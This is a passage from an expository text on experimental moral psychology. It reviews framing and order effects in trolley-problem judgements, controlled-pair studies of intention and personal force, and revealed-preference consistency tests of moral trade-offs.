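Repeating a case reveals only influences that vary from one occasion to the next. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave each person the dilemmas in the same order every time, so any effect of order on a verdict would have recurred in every round, and the verdict would have looked stable. To detect a framing effect, researchers have to vary the presentation.

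Early experiments on framing mostly tested people without philosophical training. Some philosophers replied that trained experts may not make the same errors, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes as the "expertise defense". *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups.

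Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged a switch case with a runaway boxcar and either "Push", in which somebody shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or "Drop", in which somebody pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neither.

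| Case | Average when judged first | Average when judged second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | −0.3 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | −0.5 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | +1.0 |

Switch moved most, and its average crossed the midpoint. Participants who had just condemned the push judged turning the boxcar more harshly, but those who had just approved of turning the boxcar judged the push only slightly more leniently. One reason may be that people hold their view of the push more firmly, so when they want their two answers to match, they adjust the other one. A verdict close to the midpoint is also easier to reverse, as in the contested kidney pairs. But distance from the midpoint can't fully explain why Switch moved twice as far as Drop, because both were 0.8 points from it, on opposite sides, when judged first.

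Other explanations depend on what the first case brings to mind. The push may arouse an emotion that carries over to the switch. Or it may draw attention to the person who gets killed, whom readers of the switch case can otherwise overlook while thinking about the five. On this last view, the order effect may not be a distortion, because people who judge the switch after the push might see the case more clearly. But if the push gives people a good reason to think worse of turning the boxcar, those who judged the switch first should want to revise their answer after reading about the push.

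The order also changed how many people rated the two cases differently. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, but when Push came first, 45% did. (These figures leave out the 2% of participants who rated Switch as worse.) So the order affected whether at least one person in five rated the cases differently. Still, 55% rated Push as worse even in the order that favoured equal ratings. The order cannot have created the difference between the cases, because people who judged Push first rated it 2.3 points worse than people who judged Switch first rated Switch. Hauser and colleagues also found a wide gap among people judging their first case.

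Expertise made no detectable difference. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though with only 99 people the difference could be chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no steadier. Half the participants were told to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long and became less likely to rate the cases equally, but the order affected them just as much.

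The evidence that order also changes people's principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it when the switch case came first, and 46% did when the switch case came second. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not reappear.

### Changing the wording

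The standard test of wording comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When they described the options by how many people would "be saved", 72% chose the certain programme. Only 22% chose it when they described the same options by how many would "die", although saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die.

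Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave their participants similar problems. On the first problem they read, 32% of philosophers took the gamble in the "saved" version and 79% in the "die" version. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Wording can also affect answers to trolley cases. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) describes an experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill in which more people agreed with turning the trolley when the question was worded in terms of saving the five than in terms of killing the one, although everyone knew that five would live and one would die.

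Some of this may come from misunderstanding the facts. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the certain programme would be better in the first version than in the second, and people would be right to prefer it there. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. If it did, people should have shown the same preference for a given wording whether they read it first or second, but their answers to the second problem moved towards those for the opposite wording. Experts who knew that the numbers were meant to be exact should also have shown a smaller effect. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing "exactly 200" and asking participants what they took the numbers to mean.

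*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) gives the best estimate of the average effect, combining 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive wording, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the groups differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, that is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% accepting an option.

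This average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect. McDonald and colleagues noticed that small studies with weak effects were missing, and that suspiciously many results were close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. When they estimated what the missing studies would have found, the average fell to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. Both averages describe the disease problem better than moral verdicts in general, because 207 of the 243 effects in their comparison of scenarios came from that problem or a modified version of it. A researcher with a particular pair of cases would do better to reword those cases than to rely on the average.

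### Are the effects large enough to discredit verdicts?

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable. If the same act in the same circumstances seems right in one wording and wrong in another, at least one verdict is mistaken. He concludes that we should not trust such intuitions without independent support. This would be a serious problem for moral intuitionists, who hold that some moral beliefs are justified without a supporting argument.

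Demaree-Cotton replies that this depends on how likely a framing effect is to change someone's verdict. Few philosophers think that a belief has to come from a perfectly reliable process, since even eyesight would fail that test. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton therefore uses the experiments to estimate the chance. In one, a man sells a car and lies about a known defect. When participants read about a lie to a stranger before a lie to a friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66% in the reverse order. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton estimates a 22% chance that a randomly chosen participant would have answered differently in the other order.

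McDonald and colleagues rightly object that a difference between two groups does not give an individual's chance of changing, because people may change in opposite directions and cancel out. In the car experiment, 12% of one group and 34% of the other did not rate the lie to the friend as worse. If all of the 12% would have answered the same way in the other order, the order mattered to 22% of participants. If none of them would have, it mattered to 46%. Demaree-Cotton's figure is the lowest that fits the data. But a verdict that depends on the order is wrong in only one of the two orders, so if both orders are equally common, the order would make between 11% and 23% of the verdicts wrong, well short of 45%.

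How much error is acceptable is partly a moral question. The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing effects do not undermine moral beliefs because they affect only a minority of judgements, and those only slightly. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) dispute his estimates and argue that the effects would be a problem even if he were right about their size. In their later paper, McDonald and colleagues add that a degree of unreliability that is harmless in a thought experiment may be unacceptable when a mistake would break up a family. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can also cause problems by changing how strongly people hold an intuition, even if it does not reverse it.

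Whether a split verdict persists when the cases are reworded or reordered matters more than how reliable moral intuitions are on average. The usual verdicts on the trolley cases hold up fairly well. A split that appeared when the cases were presented in one order but not the other would be unstable, even if people's moral intuitions were generally reliable.

Framing effects have held up in replications, so it would also be a mistake to treat them as noise. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, notes that psychologists once grouped them with reports that a dirty desk or a hot cup of coffee could change people's moral judgements, which have mostly failed to replicate. Knobe thinks people have stable intuitions that contradict each other. The certain programme seems right in the "saved" version, the gamble seems right in the "die" version, and it also seems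 clear that the right answer cannot depend on the wording. Someone can have all three intuitions at once, much as a visual illusion persists after we know it is one. Wanting their answers to match could also explain why people's second answers move towards their first.

If Knobe is right, people should give much the same answer each time they see the same wording and change it only when the wording changes. Testing this requires showing the same people more than one version. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects. They tested four kinds of framing on the same participants and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

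Such an experiment also needs a group that sees the same version twice, or it will count random variation as framing. In an invented example, 12% of people change their verdict when they read the same wording again, and 20% change when they read a different one. Some of the changes in that 20% are random, so the wording affects fewer people than that. If a share *f* of people have verdicts that depend on the wording, 88% of them will appear to change, because random variation cancels the effect of the wording in the other 12%. Among everyone else, 12% will appear to change. Setting 0.88*f* + 0.12(1 − *f*) = 0.20 gives *f* = 0.105, so the wording decides the verdict for about one person in ten.

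## Vary one feature at a time to find what moves the verdict

If people still judge two cases differently when the order and wording change, something in the cases is probably causing it. But the switch and footbridge cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Pushing the man requires physical contact, uses his body to stop the trolley and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. Hauser and colleagues pointed out that any of these differences, or some combination, could explain the verdicts they had collected.

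Greene's early brain-imaging studies compared whole groups of dilemmas, so they did not solve this problem. Greene counted a dilemma as "personal" only if it met three criteria. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* criticises his set of sixty dilemmas and argues that researchers must control what a dilemma contains before they can infer why people judge it as they do.

The usual remedy is a controlled pair, two cases written to differ in only one feature. If people judge the cases differently, and the writer has really changed nothing else, that feature must be the cause.

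### Three principles of harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used controlled pairs to test three principles:

- **Action:** causing harm by doing something is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act.
- **Intention:** harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect (the doctrine of double effect).
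- **Contact:** harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without touching them.

By a "principle" they meant only a feature that consistently changes people's verdicts. They made no assumption about what goes on in people's minds.

Four of their cases involve a runaway boxcar, five people in its path and a man on a footbridge. Frank pushes the man off so that his body slows the boxcar. Evan does the same by pulling a lever that drops the man. Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from dropping, but leaves it alone so that the man's body will slow the boxcar. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it.

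Frank's and Evan's cases differ in whether there is physical contact, Evan's and Jeff's in whether the agent acts, and Evan's and Dennis's in whether the man's death is a means. Dennis's case adds a footbridge to the ordinary switch case so that the victim falls to his death in all four.

The team wrote 18 such pairs, six for each principle, and 332 visitors to a website rated the cases on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), with 4 meaning permissible. In 17 pairs, the average ratings differed in the predicted direction by more than chance would easily explain. The exception was a contact pair called "Rubble", in which the difference was only 0.10 points.

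The boxcar ratings also show how much each feature contributed to the gap between pushing the man and turning the boxcar. On average, participants rated Evan's act 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's, and Dennis's 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's. So replacing the push with a lever closed about two thirds of the 1.57-point gap, and making the death a side effect closed the rest. Removing the features in the opposite order might have given different shares.

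### What people can say about their verdicts

The researchers then showed participants up to five pairs side by side and asked them to justify their ratings. They asked only about pairs that a participant had rated as the principle predicted. After setting aside 65 answers that were nonsensical or showed a misunderstanding, they had 526 justifications. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named a factual difference that could account for the ratings, even if it was not the one they had in mind. In 95% of the sufficient justifications, participants named the difference the researchers had in mind.

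| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in ratings | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Smallest and largest difference | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.10 to 1.07 |
| Sufficient justification | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a slip or added facts | 10% | 29% | 32% |

People's ratings followed the intention principle about as strongly as the contact principle, but far fewer people could state the intention principle. The difference between a means and a side effect is therefore a good example of a distinction people make but often cannot state.

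Most people noticed the difference in contact, but in 13% of the justifications they denied that the cases differed morally. One participant admitted to having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing" and found that view hard to justify. People can evidently follow a distinction that they reject once they see it. Cushman and Greene, in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, write that people "often" do this with physical force, but "often" seems a little strong for something found in 13% of justifications.

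Some people who could not explain their ratings may have had nothing to explain. The researchers asked only about ratings that fitted a principle, which would have included some that fitted by chance. That is more likely when a feature has a small effect, as in most of the intention pairs. But Cushman and colleagues found that people could justify some principles better than others even after allowing for the size of the effect. They also checked whether claims such as "I pressed the wrong button" were true. If they were, they should have followed the same share of all the pairs people judged for each principle, but they followed 9% of the intention and contact pairs and 5% of the action pairs. The team concluded that some people made up a slip because they could find no other explanation. Having people rate the same pairs twice would have been a more direct check.

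Hauser and colleagues had even more trouble getting people to state the intention principle. Two of their cases are versions of Thomson's loop case. In one, Ned turns the train and the body of the man on the loop stops it, as in Thomson's original. In the other, Oscar turns the train and a heavy object behind the man stops it, so the man's death is a side effect. Among people judging their first case, 56% accepted Ned's turning the train and 72% accepted Oscar's. But when the same people judged both cases in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. The researchers suspected that people repeated their answer because the cases looked so alike.

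They therefore contacted people who had seen only one of the two cases and showed them the other, about 20 weeks later on average. Of the 207 who replied, 68 accepted turning the train in Oscar's case and rejected it in Ned's. The researchers discarded 45 of their justifications, which were blank or relied on added assumptions. Only three of the remaining 23 people could name a difference that explained their verdicts.

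These 68 people are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had contacted only people whose first verdict fitted the principle. Nobody in that group could give the reverse split, so we cannot use the number of reverse splits to estimate how many of the 68 had changed their answer at random over 20 weeks.

People did better with the ordinary switch and footbridge cases, which differ more obviously. Of the 330 people whose justifications the team kept, 30% named some factual difference between the cases. People who had read some moral philosophy did so somewhat more often than the others (41% compared with 27%).

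Being able to state a principle does not show that it produced the verdict. Cushman and Greene describe a brain-imaging study of the action principle, which holds that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions. The study looked at a region people use when they deliberately apply explicit rules. The region was more active when people judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful actions, and it was most active in the people who condemned omissions most. If people were applying a rule that excuses omissions, it should have been most active in those who excused them most. It seems to take deliberate effort to judge an omission to be as bad as an action, and people may think of the rule they cite only after reaching their verdict.

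### From contact to personal force

In the contact pairs, contact made a difference of more than a point in the boxcar story and almost none in two others. The verdicts may have depended on some other feature that accompanied contact in only some of the stories.

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues proposed that the other feature was personal force. An agent uses personal force when the force that strikes the victim comes directly from the agent's muscles. Pushing someone with one's hands or a pole counts, but shooting them or opening a trapdoor under them does not, because the force comes from exploding gunpowder or gravity.

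Each of their participants judged one of four footbridge cases:

| How the man leaves the bridge | Close by | Contact | Personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joe pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joe opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch | Yes | No | No |
| Joe opens a trapdoor with a remote switch | No | No | No |

Each neighbouring pair in the table differs in one feature. Replacing the hands with a pole made no clear difference, and neither did moving the switch further away. But people found using the nearby switch 0.40 standard deviations more acceptable than using the pole. The team found the same pattern in a story about throwing a man off an overloaded speedboat. On the seven-point scale, participants rated pushing him by hand 2.28 on average, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbled off the back 3.3.

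*Effects of personal force and physical contact on moral decision-making* (Lynds and Mackinnon, 2024) repeated these two experiments with 268 people. Personal force was again associated with lower ratings, though *Pushing moral buttons*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

Greene's team also compared two loop cases like Ned's and Oscar's and, contrary to Hauser's team, found no difference. They attributed the conflicting results to Hauser's wording, which described the man on the track as a "heavy object" in Ned's case but not in Oscar's. Hauser's pair therefore differed in two features, and people may have objected to treating a man as an object. A controlled pair has to match in wording as well as events.

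It is therefore unclear how much the intention principle matters when nobody uses personal force. The survey by Awad and colleagues found less support for the loop than for the switch, but this does not settle the question because the loop case also adds a piece of track. *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Feltz and May that found only a small effect of harming someone as a means. The size of the effect also depended on whether the agent used personal force.

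### How widely the findings hold

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments by Greene and colleagues with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. In the trolley cases, personal force lowered ratings by 0.85, 1.10 and 0.59 points respectively on a nine-point scale. It also lowered ratings in all three clusters in the speedboat story.

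The researchers were less sure that personal force matters more when the harm is a means. In the Western cluster, personal force lowered ratings for the trolley cases by 1.23 points more when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. The difference was 1.00 in the Southern cluster and about zero in the Eastern one, but they considered the evidence from both inconclusive. They had planned for 1,800 people in each cluster but got 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern.

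One reason was that they excluded 81% of their participants from the main analysis, often for already knowing this kind of dilemma. When they included everyone, they found strong evidence of the interaction in the Eastern cluster's trolley cases too, although the speedboat results for the Eastern and Southern clusters stayed inconclusive. So the study supports a widespread effect of personal force, but it does not establish whether people in the Eastern countries combine force and intention differently.

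Awad's team found something similar when they compared countries. The gap between switch and loop was small and similar in every country with a large enough sample. The gap between loop and footbridge was about twice as big and varied more among the countries with the largest samples. This suggests culture affects how people judge the push, even though every country ranked the three cases in the same order.

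Both teams recruited mostly people with internet access, and Bago and colleagues note that they did not reach small hunter-gatherer societies. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that people in a horticultural population in Nicaragua were highly accepting of sacrificing one person to save several. The levels of acceptance in large online surveys may not hold for everybody.

### Unconscious rules, or ordinary ideas of cause and intent

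Like McMahan, the legal scholar John Mikhail, who worked with Hauser's team, uses a comparison with grammar to explain how people can follow a distinction they cannot state. English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but most cannot give the rule for ordering adjectives. Mikhail distinguishes operative principles, which guide people's verdicts, from expressed principles, which people give when asked.

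On his account, people unconsciously break a described act down into the agent's goal, the means to it and the side effects. They then check the act against a few rules that resemble legal ones, such as a ban on intentional battery, which is roughly touching or striking someone without their consent. Pushing the man off the bridge breaks this rule because striking him is part of the plan. Turning the trolley also leads to a man being struck, but only as a side effect, which the principle of double effect may permit if enough good comes of it.

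Hauser and colleagues found some support for shared operative principles. They compared verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases across dozens of subgroups, divided by traits such as age, education, religion and nationality. Every subgroup judged turning the train more permissible than shoving the man. However, the sample was heavily American, and this pair of cases does not isolate the rule about means and side effects.

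Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, proposed a simpler set of moral rules. Perhaps people just think it is wrong to cause harm intentionally, and their ordinary ideas of cause and intention explain the other differences in their verdicts. A man who rolls a ball at some bowling pins seems more like the cause of their fall than a woman who stands by and lets the ball roll. If the ball hit a child instead, the man would seem to have behaved worse than the woman.

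To test this, they rewrote the 18 pairs so that nothing important was at stake. In one of the original cases, a driver rushing five sick people to hospital knocks a climber off the road with a cord hanging from the car. In the new version, the driver is late for the theatre and knocks a rock off the road. The change was necessary because moral disapproval can affect what people say about causes. In an earlier study by Alicke, people thought a speeding driver was more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present.

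Twenty people judged these harmless cases, rating cause and intention from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). They thought agents caused outcomes much more by acting (1.80) than by failing to act (3.79). They thought agents intended an outcome more when it was a means (2.88) than when it was a side effect (4.03), but they didn't think agents caused it more. Contact made no clear difference to either rating.

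The next experiment showed that these ideas also matter when there is real harm. Five hundred people rated how wrong various selfish acts were, such as a burglar knocking over a barrel to escape from a policeman. When the burglar tried to hurt a bystander but failed, people thought the attempt was worse if the injury would have been a means (5.34 out of 7) than if it would have been a side effect (4.67). When the harm was an accident, people no longer rated it worse as a means (2.37) than as a side effect (2.76), so the distinction depended on intention.

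Both theories explain why people have trouble stating the intention principle, but they imply different features to vary next. If Cushman and Young are right, anything that makes a death seem more intended should make the act seem worse, even if the death remains a side effect. Neither cause nor intention explains the effect of contact or personal force. Cushman and Young suggest that direct physical harm may simply provoke a stronger emotion. Neither theory shows whether any of these features deserves the weight people give it.

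### Why one matched pair can mislead

Philosophers also use controlled pairs, and one of the best known shows how the method can go wrong. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels attacked the view that killing is worse than letting die. The American Medical Association had relied on that view in allowing doctors to withhold treatment but not to end a patient's life. Rachels imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who will each inherit a fortune if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and goes under, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Since the only difference is that one man killed and the other let die, Rachels concluded that this difference does not matter in itself. He argued that when killing does seem worse, something else must explain it, such as the killer's motive.

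The pair of cases in this bare-difference argument shows, at most, that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter when a man wants a child dead for money. To conclude that it never matters, we have to assume that a feature makes the same contribution wherever it appears.

In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan criticised the assumption that comparing two cases that differ in one feature shows how much that feature matters in every case. This would be true if the moral status of an act were a sum, to which each feature added or subtracted a fixed amount. But features may combine in other ways. In multiplication, for example, changing a 2 to a 3 makes no difference to the product if the other number is zero. Similarly, a boxer's consent makes it permissible to punch him but makes no difference to whether one may wave to him, so the waving case doesn't show that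 consent never matters.

Frances Kamm similarly argues that a feature can have an effect in one context but not in another, depending on what else is present. She calls this the principle of contextual interaction. It also limits what defenders of a distinction can prove. If killing is worse than letting die in one matched pair of cases, the distinction matters in that setting, but it may not matter in others.

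Cushman and Young's results fit this. In their burglar experiment, where the agents were as selfish as Smith and Jones, people rated harmful actions only 0.17 points more wrong than harmful omissions (5.68 against 5.51). In dilemmas where the agent was trying to save five lives, the difference was 0.97 points (3.75 against 2.78) among another group of participants. The stories also differed in other ways, so this is not a clean test. Still, a researcher who tested only the selfish cases would have concluded that the action principle hardly affects anyone.

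Researchers can find such an interaction by varying two features together, which takes four cases instead of two. Greene and colleagues did this with 19 of the dilemmas from the 2006 study, sorting them by whether they involved personal force and whether the harm was a means. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more permissible.

| | Side effect | Means | Effect of being a means |
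|---|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 | −0.67 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 | −1.61 |
| Effect of personal force | +0.28 | −0.66 | |

Personal force appears to make an act worse in the two means cells but not in the two side-effect cells, where the difference of +0.28 is small enough to be chance. Someone who compared only one pair would miss this contrast. Averaging the two differences gives −0.19, which suggests that force hardly matters and describes neither column well.

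If the effects of the two features added together, we could predict the last cell from the other three. Subtracting 0.67 from 4.25 because the harm is a means, then adding 0.28 for personal force, gives 3.86. The actual rating was 2.92, almost a point lower. Personal force seems to matter only when combined with intention. If the boxcar story works the same way, the 1.07-point gap between Frank and Evan depends on both men using the victim as a means.

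With only 19 dilemmas, this interaction barely reached statistical significance. Greene's team also tested it with newly written cases. In one, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off by colliding with him. In another, he pushes the man out of his way. People rated the push less acceptable than the collision or either of the loop cases, and those three did not clearly differ from one another. The man's death does not help Joe in either footbridge case, so "intention" here refers to the push, not the death. The researchers acknowledged that it is hard to say exactly what an agent intends.

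Sometimes an interaction comes only from the way researchers measure verdicts. Suppose 95% of people accept an act, and each of two bad features lowers the log-odds of acceptance by 2. Either feature alone reduces acceptance to 72%, and both together reduce it to 26%. The second feature lowers acceptance by 46 percentage points when the first is present but only 23 when it is absent, even though its effect on the log-odds is the same in both cases. Researchers should therefore check whether an interaction also appears on another scale. The interaction in the table would be hard to explain this way, because personal force did not lower the side-effect ratings at all, even though they were well above the bottom of the scale.

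Testing every combination of two features takes four cases, three features take eight, and four take sixteen. Each combination also needs several stories, so that the result does not depend on any one of them. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, prepared 46 dilemmas for this kind of work. They adjusted the wording and length and classified each dilemma by personal force, intention, who benefits and whether the harm is avoidable. All four features affected people's verdicts, as did interactions between them.

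### Try the feature on new cases

A feature that explains one set of cases may explain only those cases, so the researcher should check whether it transfers by predicting verdicts on new ones. They should write the predictions down before collecting answers, preferably for cases written by someone who does not know what is being tested. Some of the new cases should separate the feature from others that usually accompany it, as the pole case separated personal force from contact. The predictions should also be more accurate than both predictions based on rival features and always guessing the most common verdict.

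The philosopher Peter Railton tested personal force this way in 2017 on students in his introductory ethics class. In "Beckon", the bystander can beckon to a large man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it. In "Wave", the bystander can wave five workers off the track, but a sixth man will see the signal and step onto it. In "Bus", a suicide bomber is about to board a crowded bus, and the bystander can push a large man who is getting off into the bomber. The bomb will then kill those two on the pavement instead of the bomber and five passengers.

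Since beckoning and waving involve no personal force, people should accept both, and they should reject the push in Bus. The students accepted waving (87%), but only 42% accepted beckoning, and they judged Bus more like the switch than the footbridge. Railton suggested that people also consider what sort of person would do such a thing. When he asked students about this, 79% said they would have less trust in a roommate who had beckoned, whereas 68% said their trust in one who had waved would not change.

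But Wave and Beckon differ in more than the gesture. The man in Beckon dies as a means, because his body stops the trolley, while the man in Wave dies as a side effect. McHugh and colleagues therefore wrote a version of Wave in which the death is a means and a version of Beckon in which it is a side effect, and had 305 students at the University of Limerick judge all four. The gesture made no difference, but whether the death was a means shifted the students' judgments by about 55 percentage points, judging from the published test statistics.

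So the intention principle passed a transfer check that personal force had failed, and it predicted verdicts even in cases that Railton had written to test something else. But its effect in the beckoning and waving cases was surprisingly large. The same distinction made a 16-point difference in Hauser's loop cases, and Greene's team could not detect an effect there. Something in the beckoning and waving cases must strengthen the effect, or something in the loop cases must weaken it. Until researchers know which, they cannot use the principle to predict how many people will accept a new case.

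Bus is a problem for both principles. The bystander uses personal force and uses the large man's body as a means, the combination that people condemned most in the earlier experiments. Railton's classes were small, with at most 45 students answering, but the result is worth testing with a controlled pair of cases. One could replace the bomber with an unattended bomb rolling towards the door, and keep the push, the victim and the number of passengers the same. If people then reject the push, the presence of an attacker made it acceptable in Bus, and the account of what moves their verdicts needs to include that feature.

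## Test whether the whole pattern of verdicts hangs together

A controlled pair of cases can show that a feature changes people's verdicts. When people judge dozens of related cases, researchers can look for problems that no single pair would reveal. They can test whether one ranking of outcomes, from best to worst, could have produced all of a person's choices. They can also measure how much of the pattern a theory fails to explain, and how much of that failure is noise.

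### Choices that no ranking could produce

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains the ranking test, which economists devised to study shoppers. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another is cheaper reveals that she prefers the first. If she later buys the second basket when the first is cheaper, no ranking of baskets can explain both purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such reversals, along with longer cycles in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

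To state it exactly, write *x* R *y* if she chose *x* when *y* cost no more, and *x* P *y* if she chose *x* when *y* cost strictly less. Her choices satisfy GARP if they contain no chain

*x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ with *x*ₖ P *x*₁

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them. A utility function gives every basket a score, and "well-behaved" here mainly means that a basket with more of everything always scores higher. Without some such assumption, any set of choices would pass the test, because a person who was indifferent between all baskets could have made them. The theorem shows only that a ranking could have produced the choices, not that the person had one in mind.

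Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, adapted the test to moral verdicts. Trolley cases offer only two options, so they wrote a dilemma that allows compromises. Countries A and B are at war, and A is certain to win. A can keep fighting with conventional weapons, which will kill soldiers on both sides, or it can bomb B's civilians to force an earlier surrender. The more civilians it kills, the fewer soldiers die. Participants choose the combination of civilian and soldier deaths that feels morally right to them.

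The researchers treated each answer as a basket of lives, (*c*, *s*), where *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved, both in millions. The "price" is the number of soldiers the country must give up to spare one civilian, and it varies across scenarios.

Two of their scenarios show what a violation looks like. In one, 3 million civilians and 6 million soldiers are at risk, and each civilian death saves two soldiers. The available outcomes lie on the line *s* = 6 − 2*c*, where *c* and *s* are the millions of civilians and soldiers saved. A hypothetical participant picks (2, 2), saving 2 million of each. In the other scenario, 4 million civilians and 5 million soldiers are at risk, and each civilian death saves 1.25 soldiers, so *s* = 5 − 1.25*c*. The same participant picks (0, 5), saving every soldier and killing every civilian at risk.

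- In the first scenario, she could have had (0, 6). That is better than (0, 5), because it saves another million soldiers and spares just as many civilians. She chose (2, 2) instead, so (2, 2) must rank above (0, 5).
- In the second scenario, she could have had (2, 2.5), which is better than (2, 2). She chose (0, 5) instead, so (0, 5) must rank above (2, 2).

No ranking can do both. The contradiction remains even though participants saw menus rounded to whole millions and the second menu offered (2, 2) itself. Her choices also look odd without the algebra, because she sacrificed a third of the civilians when each death saved two soldiers, but all of them when each death saved fewer than two.

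Economists can also measure how serious a violation is. In the second scenario, sparing 2 million civilians means giving up 2.5 million soldiers. Since (2, 2) also spares 2 million soldiers, it uses 4.5 of the 5 million soldiers' lives available and leaves 10% unused. In the first scenario, (0, 5) leaves a sixth unused. If we count her as rejecting an option only when it left more than 10% unused, the contradiction disappears. Her two choices therefore score 0.9 on the critical cost efficiency index, on which consistent choices score 1.

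Passing the test means little if it is hard to fail. Someone who picked at random from the two rounded menus would contradict herself in only 5 of the 20 possible combinations. Adding scenarios helps, because each new choice can conflict with any earlier one. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the usual safeguard to the economists Gary Becker and Stephen Bronars, who studied how shoppers choosing at random would do.

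### The war dilemma

Guzmán and colleagues asked 1,745 American adults to judge each of 21 scenarios under two descriptions of the war. Everyone judged a baseline version, in which the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. For the second description, 845 people judged a version in which the civilians had supported the war, and 900 judged one in which the soldiers had volunteered.

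The researchers compared participants with three groups of simulated people. The first group chose at random. The second was a tougher comparison, in which each simulated person's 21 answers came from different, randomly selected participants. This group responded to the numbers as real people did on average, but its members had no standard of their own. Members of the third group chose consistently apart from one random slip. The table shows the results for the baseline description.

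| | No GARP violations | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who chose compromises | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: random choices | about 0% | 61 |
| Simulated: answers taken from different participants | about 0% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one slip | 39% | 1 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations, compared with at most 1% of simulated participants whose answers were drawn from theirs. Violation counts can look alarming because one bad choice can create many violations. A cycle through five outcomes counts as 15 violations, and 21 answers can produce up to 152.

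The figure for all participants somewhat overstates their consistency, because anyone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, passes automatically. People who compromised had many more ways to fail. Most participants compromised at least once, and between 58% and 64% of those who did had no violations, depending on the version.

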